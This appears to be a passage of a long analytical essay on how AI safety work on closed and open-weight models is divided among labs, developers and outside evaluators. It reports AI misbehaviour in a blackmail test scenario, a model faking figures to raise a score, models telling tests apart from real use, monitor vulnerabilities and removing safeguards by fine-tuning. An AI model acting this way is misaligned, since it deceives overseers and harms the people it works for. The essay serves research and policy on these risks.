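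Outsiders also can't see the answers a model nearly gave. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, but a chat service shows only the text the model produces. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of someone who forgot her pillow and filled an old sweater with something else. To test a model's understanding of the physical world, they would compare the probabilities it gives to "leaves" and "water" as the filling, even if neither is its first choice. A safety researcher might similarly want to know how close a model came to giving a harmful answer.

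Researchers can still use closed models to show that a flaw exists. One successful jailbreak is enough, and nobody needs the weights to report it. Failed attempts, even a hundred of them, prove much less because the company may change the product the following week. Researchers can in principle compare closed models if each company keeps the version fixed and lets them separate the model from the rest of the product. They can't study a model's internals without deeper access.

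Michaelov and colleagues therefore advise researchers to use an open-weight model whenever they can. The drawback for safety research is that the most capable models are closed, and some dangers may appear in them first. The three problems also come from working outside the laboratory. Its own staff can keep a version fixed, switch off the filters and read the probabilities, so an experiment that is unreliable when outsiders run it can be sound when staff do.

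### Tracing a fault to its training data

Weights aren't always enough either. Finding out which training examples caused a fault requires the examples themselves, which most open-weight developers keep private. But Ai2, a non-profit research institute, publishes the training data, recipes and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) for its Olmo models. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, used them to trace an unwanted behaviour in OLMo 2 7B.

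Ai2 had trained this model to answer questions in two main steps. It first showed the model examples of good answers. It then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which pairs an accepted answer with a rejected one and trains the model to favour the accepted one. After the first step, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it often complied with such requests if they included an instruction about format, such as a limit of 50 words. Without that instruction, both versions refused.

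Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes how two researchers found the cause. They took 150 prompts on which the earlier version refused and the later one complied. They fed both answers to the earlier version and averaged its activations over each answer. Subtracting the average for the refusal from the average for the harmful answer gave a list of numbers, or vector, and the mean of these over all the prompts was a vector *b* that represented the unwanted change. They then did the same for each of the 378,000 DPO examples, subtracting the rejected answer from the accepted one to get a vector *d*. Each example's score was the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

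score = (*b* · *d*) / (|*b*| |*d*|)

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a high score means the example pushes the model in the same direction as the unwanted change. In the highest-scoring examples, the accepted answer typically complied with a crude or harmful request and the rejected answer refused it.

A high score could be a coincidence, so the researchers edited the data and repeated the DPO step. Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring examples cut harmful answers by 63% on 120 separate prompts, with no loss on tests of mathematics, following instructions or needless refusals. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers cut harmful answers by 78% but slightly lowered the mathematics score. The answers in the data came from twenty other language models, and leaving out those from the four worst cut harmful answers by 84%. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 and $500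 for the two alternatives the researchers tried.

This is strong evidence that the data caused the behaviour, since the behaviour changed when the researchers changed only the data. The method ranks individual examples, but the experiment tested removing thousands at once, about 8% of the data.

In a larger Goodfire project, *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such faults before training. They studied Dolci, the preference data for Olmo 3, which has about 260,000 pairs of answers, and used a model's internals to estimate which concepts the accepted answers would strengthen. Their predictions closely matched the changes after training for broad features of the answers (R² = 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit), but the match was weaker for behaviours that depend on the prompt (R² = 0.58).

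DPO on this data improved general performance but made Olmo and Llama models more willing to answer harmful requests. Changing the reward during training largely corrected this. Narrower faults were harder to remove. The team tried to reduce four, including flattery in answers about physics, but only the invention of web links fell by a statistically significant amount. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* acknowledges that even this correction was partial. Goodfire sells software based on the method, but anyone can check much of the work because the data and checkpoints are public.

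It is less clear how much a developer has to publish for this kind of research. Ai2 (2026) says Goodfire needed the preference data, checkpoints, recipes and evaluations. But some of the experiments used Meta's Llama, whose original training data is private, and trained it further on Ai2's data. Publishing only the data for the last stages of training might therefore be a useful compromise. It would not reveal everything, since one unwanted behaviour in Goodfire's tests persisted after preference examples were removed, probably because the model had also learned it at an earlier stage. Other questions require the original data as well. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how two researchers used Olmo's training documents to trace where its social reasoning came from.

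### Work that only a closed laboratory can do

Ai2 can't publish the newest closed models or records of how people use them, because it has neither. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes research that depends on both. OpenAI uses one of its models to review the sessions of its own coding agents (models that carry out programming tasks by themselves). The reviewing model reads the agents' reasoning and actions and passes suspicious cases to staff. Outsiders can build artificial tests of the same behaviour, but they can't find out how often it happens at OpenAI.

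The laboratory has a similar advantage in investigating incidents. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* notes that the model's owner can compare versions of the weights and look for the training data responsible, while a regulator who investigates afterwards typically has only inputs and outputs.

Only Anthropic could have run the experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), and only Anthropic can repeat it, because it used an unreleased early version of Claude Opus 4.8. This version had not yet had most of its safety training. The researchers had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, design training data to correct ten faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and brought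 the early version to a score of 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

However, most of the same paper is about other developers' models. Claude agents worked on the ten faults in small open-weight models from Alibaba, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Ai2, with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one chip, so the agents could try 1,601 methods in all. For every fault, the leading method improved the model on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Human researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method did better than theirs on all seven, though the humans had no chance to revise their ideas.

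Anthropic's team published the code, so here a closed laboratory has produced something that open-weight developers can use. But Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements persist through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. An open-weight developer would also want to know whether a user could deliberately remove them.

Small models take little compute to study, but results from them can be misleading. Researchers sometimes train one to have a known trait and then check whether their tools can detect it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that generating the training data differently made such models harder to interpret and changed which training methods came out best. It makes sense for many groups to develop methods on small open models and for closed laboratories to check the promising ones on their largest models, because outsiders can't run those checks.

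### Sixteen problems with open-weight models

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved problems in making open-weight models safer. It leaves out safeguards that users can switch off, such as separate filters. It doesn't assign the problems to anyone, so the last column of the table is based on a rough test of ownership. A problem has a natural owner if some party already needs the answer for its own work and has the access needed to look for it.

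| Stage | Problem | Natural owner |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which harms filtering can prevent | Developers that filter |
| Training data | Filtering across languages, media and larger datasets | Developers that filter |
| Training data | How dangerous abilities arise from harmless data | None |
| Training | Removing knowledge so that it stays removed | None |
| Training | Changing a model's beliefs about dangerous procedures without side effects | None |
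| Training | Stopping a model from using harmful material it looks up | None |
| Tampering tests | Shared benchmarks and methods | Government testers |
| Tampering tests | Which modifications reveal the worst case | Government testers |
| Tampering tests | Which attacks and defences work best | Government testers |
| Tampering tests | Testing thousands of models | Repositories |
| Staged release | Preventing theft of the part of a model kept on a server | Developers using such a release |
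| Staged release | Making split models faster and cheaper | Developers using such a release |
| Staged release | Tying models to particular hardware or encrypting them | None |
| Tracing | Watermarks that survive modification | None |
| Tracing | Working out which models descend from which | Repositories |
| Tracing | Proving how a developer trained a model | None |

Seven of the 16 problems have no natural owner, but they are not equally important. Casper and colleagues expect hardware locks, encryption and proofs of training to be useful only in niche cases, so little is lost if those wait. The three training problems are more serious because they concern the durable safeguard that nobody in the four-developer example would buy alone. Researchers who invent defences often report that their defences withstand thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning, but when other researchers attack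 them, the best have held for only several hundred training steps. An attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to break even a defence that lasted for thousands of steps.

Removing knowledge from a model also has a limit that better training may not fix. One model with little knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or paper.

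Developers have published little about most of this work. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of the ten most downloaded families of language models from 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety. Only the report on OpenAI's gpt-oss described tests of harmful fine-tuning, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or tracing. Developers may do more than they report, but weak incentives would produce this pattern. Individual researchers also get little reward for this work, since any safeguard in an open-weight model can eventually be broken with enough effort.

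University groups and government institutes could work on the training problems, because many suitable model weights are public. They would need computing power and, in some cases, permission. Some large open-weight developers place legal or technical barriers to good-faith safety tests, even though anyone can download their models.

### Who can do what

The table covers what each party can do with its usual access. "Outside researchers" includes universities, non-profits and government institutes. A company counts under more than one heading if it does more than one kind of business.

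| Task | Closed laboratory | Open-weight developer | Host | Outside researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding jailbreaks by prompting | Any available model | Any available model | Any available model | Any available model |
| Measuring harm after fine-tuning | Its own models and open-weight ones | Its own models and other open-weight ones | Open-weight models | Open-weight models; closed ones only within API limits |
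| Explaining behaviour from internals | Its own models and open-weight ones | Its own models and other open-weight ones | Open-weight models | Open-weight models |
| Tracing behaviour to training data | Its own models | Its own models | Only with published data | Only with published data |
| Studying real use and misuse | Its own customers | Customers of its own service | Inference providers: their customers | Only with shared records |
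| Testing unreleased models | Its own models | Its own models | By invitation | By invitation |
| Developing tamper-resistant safeguards | Yes, but with little private gain | Yes, if it can afford to | Rarely | Yes, with enough computing power |
| Tracing altered copies | Only those made public | Can add a watermark before release | Repositories: everything they store | Only those made public |

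## What closed laboratories owe beyond their own models

Nobody else can monitor or repair a closed model, so a closed laboratory has to do that work itself. There is more disagreement about whether the laboratory also owes anything to people who use other companies' models. If duties depend on capacity or contribution, it does. It could publish its safety methods, release tools and test models, give outsiders deep access, or research safeguards that survive the release of weights. Publishing a finished method takes some staff time, whereas developing a durable safeguard could take years of research and might not work.

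### Publishing methods: the Jacobian Lens

A published safety method is a public good, and sharing it costs little once a laboratory has paid to develop it. But sharing helps only if others can make the method work. The Jacobian Lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, is a useful test case because several outside groups have since tried it.

The Jacobian lens is a tool for reading words out of a model's activations before the model writes them. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), it finds, for each word in the model's vocabulary, the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to write that word later. The Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Here the inputs are the activations at one layer, and the outputs are the model's later predictions. Researchers average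 this matrix over a number of passages and can then apply it to new text to get a ranked list of words for each layer and position.

For example, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens returned "spider", although neither the question nor the answer ("8") contains that word. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6", which shows that the pattern helped determine the answer.

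The lens has similar uses in safety research. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did, but the lens returned "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed such patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail, so its good behaviour may have depended partly on signs that the situation was a test. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 put false figures in a file to improve a score it was supposed to earn, and the lens returned "manipulation" as the model typed them.

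Anthropic released code for the lens and helped the website Neuronpedia build a demonstration on open-weight models. Fireworks AI, an inference provider, then fitted the lens to Moonshot's Kimi K3 and to a small Qwen model from Alibaba. Fireworks repeated an Anthropic experiment in which the model copies a sentence about a painting while concentrating on either a sum or citrus fruit. Kimi wrote the same sentence both times, but the lens returned arithmetic words at 9 of 10 positions in the first run and citrus words at 8 of 10 in the second, with no overlap between them.

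Fireworks AI also checked 20 lists of related words on ten prompts. For Kimi, at least one word from every list appeared in the lens's top ten, but this proves little because Fireworks AI had used Kimi's results to select the lists. On Qwen, 19 of the same 20 lists succeeded, which is better evidence. The lens reads one token at a time, so it missed the numbers 21 and 42, which Qwen splits into two tokens each. Fitting the lens to Kimi took about 592 hours of chip time, which is manageable for a company but could be difficult for a small university group.

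This shows that the method works outside Anthropic, but not yet that it makes other companies' models safer. Fireworks AI sells access to both models, and it ran no tests aimed at catching a model misbehaving.

Rivals sometimes improve the methods they adopt, though closed laboratories may complain that publication lets them free-ride. Alibaba paid nothing for the lens, but in August its researchers Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) analysed the mathematics of the lens in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* and proposed a change that makes it better at finding the correct intermediate concepts. In October, *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, by Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) at MIT and Cornell, showed which kinds of features the lens tends to detect. Anthropic can use both results for free. Most companies that adopt a method will never improve it, but a rival that becomes safer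 does the publisher little harm, except where safety is a selling point.

A more difficult objection is that safety methods can also make models more capable. In 2022, for example, Anthropic used reinforcement learning from human feedback to make an assistant both more helpful and more harmless. The lens might have the same problem. When Anthropic's researchers deleted the patterns it finds, Claude's multi-step reasoning fell to almost nothing, so those patterns would interest anyone trying to improve a model's reasoning. A laboratory could reasonably delay publishing a method that would mainly speed up its rivals. But almost anything that explains how a model works might help someone improve it, so that argument could justify withholding nearly all of the research. A laboratory that withholds a method should at least let an outside evaluator see it and judge the reason for withholding it.

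Publishing research can also be a form of publicity. Anthropic named its finding after a theory of human consciousness, which was bound to attract attention, though it wrote that the results do not show whether Claude is conscious. Hugging Face's *J-Space* considers the word "conscious" premature but still reproduces a small example on an open model. The publisher's motives don't matter much if other people can run the method, but they are a good reason not to measure this duty by counting papers. A better test is whether someone outside the laboratory has made the method work on a model that the laboratory did not train, as has happened with the lens. Trade secrets are rarely a good excuse for failing this test, because a laboratory can demonstrate most methods on someone else's open-weight model.

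### Releasing tools and test models

If a laboratory publishes only a paper, other researchers have to build the software themselves. Anthropic has released several tools that spare them this work, including Petri (October 2025), which uses AI agents to create situations that test another model's behaviour, and Bloom (December 2025), which generates tests for whatever behaviour the user chooses. In March 2026 it also released AuditBench, a collection of 56 models that researchers deliberately trained to have hidden behaviours.

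Publishing models with known faults is useful because researchers need them to measure how often an audit misses hidden faults. Training dozens of these models is expensive for a small group, and it would be wasteful for every group to repeat the work. A large collection also makes it less likely that a tool looks good only because of how someone trained one test model, a concern that *The Model Organism Lottery* raises.

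The timing of open releases also matters. In March 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which auditors looked for a hidden objective in a model the company had trained. An open-source replication of that model appeared only in December. That nine-month delay is longer than most estimates of the gap between closed and open-weight models, so outsiders could have been practising on methods that were already out of date. A laboratory could shorten the delay by building the open version alongside the original.

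A testing tool needs further work after its release. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and Anthropic updated Petri in January 2026 partly to counter this, also adding 70 new scenarios. It has since studied whether giving the auditor resources from real deployments, which outsiders lack, makes coding audits more realistic. Developers, open or closed, can also train their models to pass a published test, so tools such as Bloom, which can produce new tests, stay useful longer than a fixed list of questions.

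Test models need some care too, since a model trained to deceive could in principle be misused. The added risk is small when the model is weak, and anyone who has a stronger model's weights can already retrain it to behave badly.

A laboratory has met this duty if its tools run on other companies' models and it keeps them working as new models appear. The best evidence would be outsiders using the tools to find faults that the laboratory had missed.

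### Giving outsiders deep access

Closed laboratories already let outsiders test unreleased models. OpenAI has done so since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of deception, laboratory planning and offensive cyber abilities. Such tests reveal much more about what a model can do than about how the company trained it, how it behaves when staff use it, or whether the company's monitoring would catch it misbehaving.

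Deeper access has already produced useful findings. In March 2026, METR, a non-profit evaluator, reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported similar results from a comparable exercise at OpenAI.

Anthropic went further on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic can't veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a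 una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what was removed.

These terms apply only to the highest of three tiers, and METR is the only evaluator in it. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what they may receive, including model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring records and discussions with staff. Each assessor gets only what it and OpenAI agree its study needs. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

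The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with the four at OpenAI. The blogger thezvi quotes many of the OpenAI terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it studies | Particular terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No veto; redactions only in narrow, fixed categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI must confirm what staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
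| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

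Apollo's terms give it some protection. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions weaken its conclusions. If OpenAI declines to confirm something staff said, Apollo can report that too. But OpenAI can have evidence removed, and Apollo can talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved.

Critics say this is nothing like an employee's access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read Slack, where staff talk to each other. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often also approves the research teams' members. As thezvi notes, none of the studies covers whether OpenAI follows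 its own safety commitments. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

The critics are right about the promise. OpenAI's programme is still useful because it gives some assessors training records that outsiders seldom see, but Anthropic's arrangement is clearly deeper. Neither is fully independent, because both laboratories chose their assessors. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but banks don't choose their examiners. METR does at least have its own funding, with commitments of about $71 million raised in six months.

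Trade secrets are a much better excuse for limiting what outside evaluators see than for not publishing a method. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Confidentiality agreements stop METR's team from sharing its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. Leaks are possible. Attackers stole one of METR's API keys in 2026 and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But Reuters reports that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Letting evaluators see most of this information, and say when a redaction matters, seems a fair compromise.

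Access is also of little use to outside researchers without enough time. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, outside researchers got six days on site to investigate. Mother Jones reports that the researchers had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

How much of this reaches people outside the laboratory matters when dividing duties. METR's findings about monitoring could help anyone who runs AI agents. Goodfire's work will mainly help OpenAI, which makes it closer to contract research. A laboratory should get credit for the reports that evaluators publish and for keeping a public record of any access it refused. METR published reviews of two chapters of Anthropic's risk report on 20 October and 5 November, which is encouraging, although it had been reviewing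 such reports before it got the new access.

### Distillation and the safeguards it leaves behind

Closed laboratories may also contribute to the risk from open-weight models through distillation. A model trained on a closed model's answers can pick up some of the closed model's ability, even though its developer never had the original weights.

A developer who trains an open-weight model on a closed model's outputs can reproduce much of the closed model's skill at some task but few of its protections. The closed laboratory's classifiers and customer checks run on its own servers, so they have no effect on the new model. Refusals carry over only if the training data includes them, and someone who wants a better coding model has little reason to collect refusals about poisons.

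Models can also pass on faults. *Subliminal Learning*, an Anthropic study from July 2025, found that a model can become misaligned by training on a misaligned model's reasoning, even when that reasoning looks fine. Goodfire's work on OLMo 2 similarly traced much of the harmful behaviour to answers from a few other models.

A developer that distils a model against its owner's terms should bear most of the responsibility for the result, because it chose to train the new model and publish it without equivalent safeguards. But the closed laboratory earned money from the answers and should know that distillation happens. It owes reasonable precautions against large-scale extraction, and a warning if it discovers a fault that its answers could pass on to other models. If it permits others to train on its answers, it owes more. Precautions against extraction also protect its business, so they shouldn't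 count for much toward what it owes others.

Distillation weakens the claim that closed laboratories have no responsibility for open-weight risks, and it strengthens the case for them to help with safeguards built into the weights. Its effect is too hard to measure to determine anyone's exact share of the responsibility.

### Safeguards that survive the release of weights: GRAM

In July 2026, AE Studio, a software company that also does AI safety research, and Anthropic published *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules, or GRAM, a method that is meant to keep dangerous knowledge in a separate part of the model that the developer can delete. Eight of the eleven researchers work at AE Studio and two at Anthropic, which also supplied computing power.

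The researchers first label the training text as general or as belonging to a dual-use category, such as virology, which covers knowledge that people can use for good or harm. Before training, they add a module, which is a small group of extra neurons, to every layer of the model for each dual-use category. They then train the model on both kinds of text, with different rules for each kind.

When the model processes virology text, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the next word. Training on this text always adjusts the module but adjusts the general weights only some of the time, so virology knowledge collects mainly in the module. In the experiment with realistic data, training adjusted the general weights on half of the virology batches. Lowering this share would isolate the knowledge more strictly but make the full model worse at virology.

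When the model processes general text, the general weights learn in the usual way. In a fifth of these batches, training also switches on one module at random, so that the model learns to work with or without it. The output of each of these layers is

output = *E*₀(*x*) + *m*₁*E*₁(*x*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*x*) + …

where *x* is the input, *E*₀ is the general part, and each other *E* is a module. Each *m* is 1 if its module is present and 0 if it isn't. To remove a category, the developer sets its *m* to 0 or deletes the module's weights from the file. Four modules allow 16 versions of the model from one training run.

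Roland and colleagues measured the results with a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model, trained on all the data, would need to predict a kind of text as well as the tested model does. A ratio of 1 means the tested model matches the ordinary one, and it should score much lower on a removed category. In a first experiment with children's stories, a 26-million-parameter GRAM model scored 0.95 on topics it was meant to keep, while separate models that had never seen the unwanted topics scored 0.96. On one removed topic, stories about deadlines, GRAM scored 0.61 and the separate models scored 0.65.

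The more realistic experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four categories: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. The researchers compared GRAM mainly with three alternatives:

- Data filtering, which trains a separate model for each version and leaves out the unwanted text.
- LoRA, which trains a small add-on for each category on top of a model that has seen only general text.
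- MaxEnt, an unlearning method that takes a finished model and makes its predictions on the unwanted text as uncertain as possible.

GRAM and LoRA both came close to filtering's results, with one-fifth of the compute that filtering needed to train five versions of the model. Real data often lacks labels. When half of the training text was unlabelled, GRAM scored 0.60 on removed categories, while filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85 because they had learned dangerous material from that text. GRAM could also combine several modules without losing performance, while LoRA's add-ons interfered with each other.

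The researchers tested resistance to retraining by fine-tuning each model on 512 passages, about half a million tokens, from each category it was supposed to lack. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering. Retraining mostly reversed MaxEnt's removal, which fits the poor record of other safeguards added after training.

The researchers then trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. Compared with ordinary models of the same size, the larger models were worse at the removed subject and recovered less of it after retraining. Roland and colleagues ran only one model at each of the two largest sizes, and at 5 billion parameters GRAM's score on the subject it was meant to keep did not fit the trend. They also caution, in a plainer account of the work, that larger models remain better at the removed subjects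 in absolute terms.

The improvement in resistance is less impressive than it sounds because the attack stayed the same size while the training data grew. If the text grew in proportion to model size, the attacker's half a million tokens equalled about 20% of the text in each category for the smallest model but only 0.2% for the largest. A real attacker with the weights of a large model could use far more tokens, which Roland and colleagues expect would partly restore the knowledge even in filtered models.

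*An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is "not sure it ever will be" used in one. Nobody has tested it on a model as large as the leading ones or knows how it interacts with the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That training could mix the separated knowledge back in. The experiments measured next-word prediction rather than practical tasks. Adopting GRAM would also complicate a very expensive training run, and some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with useful knowledge to separate.

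GRAM could still help open-weight developers, who could delete the dangerous modules before publishing. Its cost advantage would matter less to a developer that wants just one version, without virology, because that developer can filter the data and train once. GRAM is more attractive to a company that wants to sell a full version to approved customers and publish a reduced one, or that can't label its data reliably.

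As with other ways of removing knowledge from a model, a user can still put the missing information in the prompt. In an online discussion of the method, Roland and colleagues argue that removal is still useful because an attacker must then find and supply a great deal of material. They add that a closed model's developer could watch for this and intervene, so the protection is weaker for open-weight models, where it is most needed.

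GRAM may also help closed laboratories in a way that the experiments did not test. If the version they sell to the public lacks detailed virology knowledge, people who train other models on its answers should find it harder to obtain that knowledge. The reduced model would be less able to produce such answers, whereas a classifier is only meant to block them.

This changes the earlier example of four developers, in which a durable safeguard was worth nothing to closed laboratories A and B. Suppose it is worth 3 to each of them, because they can sell different versions to different customers, and still 6 to each of the open-weight developers, C and D. If they share the cost of 8 according to benefit, A and B pay about 1.3 each and C and D about 2.7 each. It also becomes harder for C and D to free-ride, because A and B together gain only 6 and so would not pay the whole 8 themselves.

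A closed laboratory can commit to funding the next experiment on a durable safeguard, but it can't guarantee that the safeguard will work, so it would be unfair to judge whether it has met this duty by success alone. For GRAM, the next experiment would involve training a larger model, turning it into an assistant, deleting its dangerous modules and publishing the weights. Independent researchers should then try to restore the deleted knowledge with much more than half a million tokens, and publish the result even if they succeed.

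## What open-weight developers owe before and after release

GRAM may never be used in a published model, and an open-weight developer that plans a release next month has to rely on existing methods. Its duties, in order, are to choose the training data, test the finished model, decide how to release it, document it and track what people do with the copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) covers much the same steps. Five of its eight contributors work for Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and three work for Z.ai, a leading open-weight developer, so the framework is partly a developer's own account of what companies like it should do.

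### Filtering the training data

Users can't unlock dangerous knowledge that a model never learned. The best evidence that developers can keep a model from learning it comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), whose study *Deep Ignorance* is behind AISI's high opinion of filtering. They wanted to train models that knew little of the biology that could help someone make a weapon.

The researchers first had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched the training data for those terms. About 91% of the training documents contained too few of the terms to need further checking. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, then separated the worrying documents from ordinary biology in the remainder. Both stages together took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers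 skipped the classifier and deleted every document the word search had flagged, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage and 9% in a shorter final stage.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some not. They tested them with multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models did badly on these questions but matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

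The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training (a step is one adjustment of the weights) on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. This was a much harder test than the GRAM experiments, which used only about half a million tokens for the same purpose, although the two studies measured success differently.

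The filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, as a search tool might. A second technique, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful subjects, helped, but no defence in the study withstood further training combined with supplied information. This is a serious limitation now that many people use models as agents with web access. The models were also small, and O'Brien and colleagues did not train them to act as assistants. The results show what information a small model retains, which is only one factor in whether a large model could help an attacker.

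Filtering also works better for some purposes than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that it can remove a model's knowledge of whole fields of science, but does not durably prevent toxic language or keep the model refusing harmful requests. OpenAI tried a form of filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Developers seldom publish how much data they removed, so it is hard to tell why results differ.

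Cyber ability is probably the hardest case, because attackers and defenders need much the same skills. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further. Its score rose from 41% to 64% on an index of cyber tests, and from 13% to 67% on general work in a computer terminal. Since the base model was the same, much of the new cyber ability probably came with better coding and tool use. If so, removing descriptions of cyberattacks from the original training data would have limited cyber ability much less than removing virology limits biological ability.

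It is reasonable to expect any developer of a capable open-weight model to filter dangerous biology out of the training data and to publish its method, the amount it removed and the effect. Filtering takes few resources, and its benefit lasts longer than that of any other tested safeguard. For cyber capabilities, developers have to rely more on testing and on deciding whether to release the model.

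### Testing the worst version a user could make

Researchers from the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, tested 21 popular open-weight models. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that the researchers could bypass the built-in protections of all 21 by modifying the models.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without their safeguards, at sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and found that removing the safeguards exposed more dangerous abilities in larger models. This is a good reason to expect more testing from developers of large models.

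OpenAI's 2025 tests of gpt-oss are the best example of how to test an open-weight model for worst-case misuse. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model as a determined attacker might, making one copy as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. They then compared both with other open-weight and closed models to see how dangerous they were. OpenAI already had a threshold for judging the results, because its internal safety rules call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability.

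Wallace and colleagues report that the altered copies did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the High level. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even though OpenAI had used its own advanced training methods on it. But Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on one test of practical biological knowledge. The best models on that test came within five points of the estimated score of human experts.

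OpenAI also let outsiders criticise the tests before the release. METR (2025) pointed out that scores had already passed the baselines on three of four biology evaluations. A great deal therefore depended on the fourth, and METR asked for extra checks on it. OpenAI adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations and explained why it rejected the others. METR thought OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent recommendations.

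This is a good standard for other developers, with two reservations. OpenAI set the threshold and made the final decision itself. The tests also showed only the worst that OpenAI could do with gpt-oss in August 2025. Training methods have since improved a great deal, and anyone can apply the newer methods to the same weights.

Few developers come close to this standard. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, argues that most existing evaluation practices suit closed models and overlook the particular risks of open-weight ones. It proposes four criteria for evaluations that account for those risks. Of the 37 families of open-weight models released from January 2025 to April 2026, only one met all four, and most met none. Because the review covers 16 months of releases, a few careless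 companies can't account for the whole problem.

### Which attacker to assume

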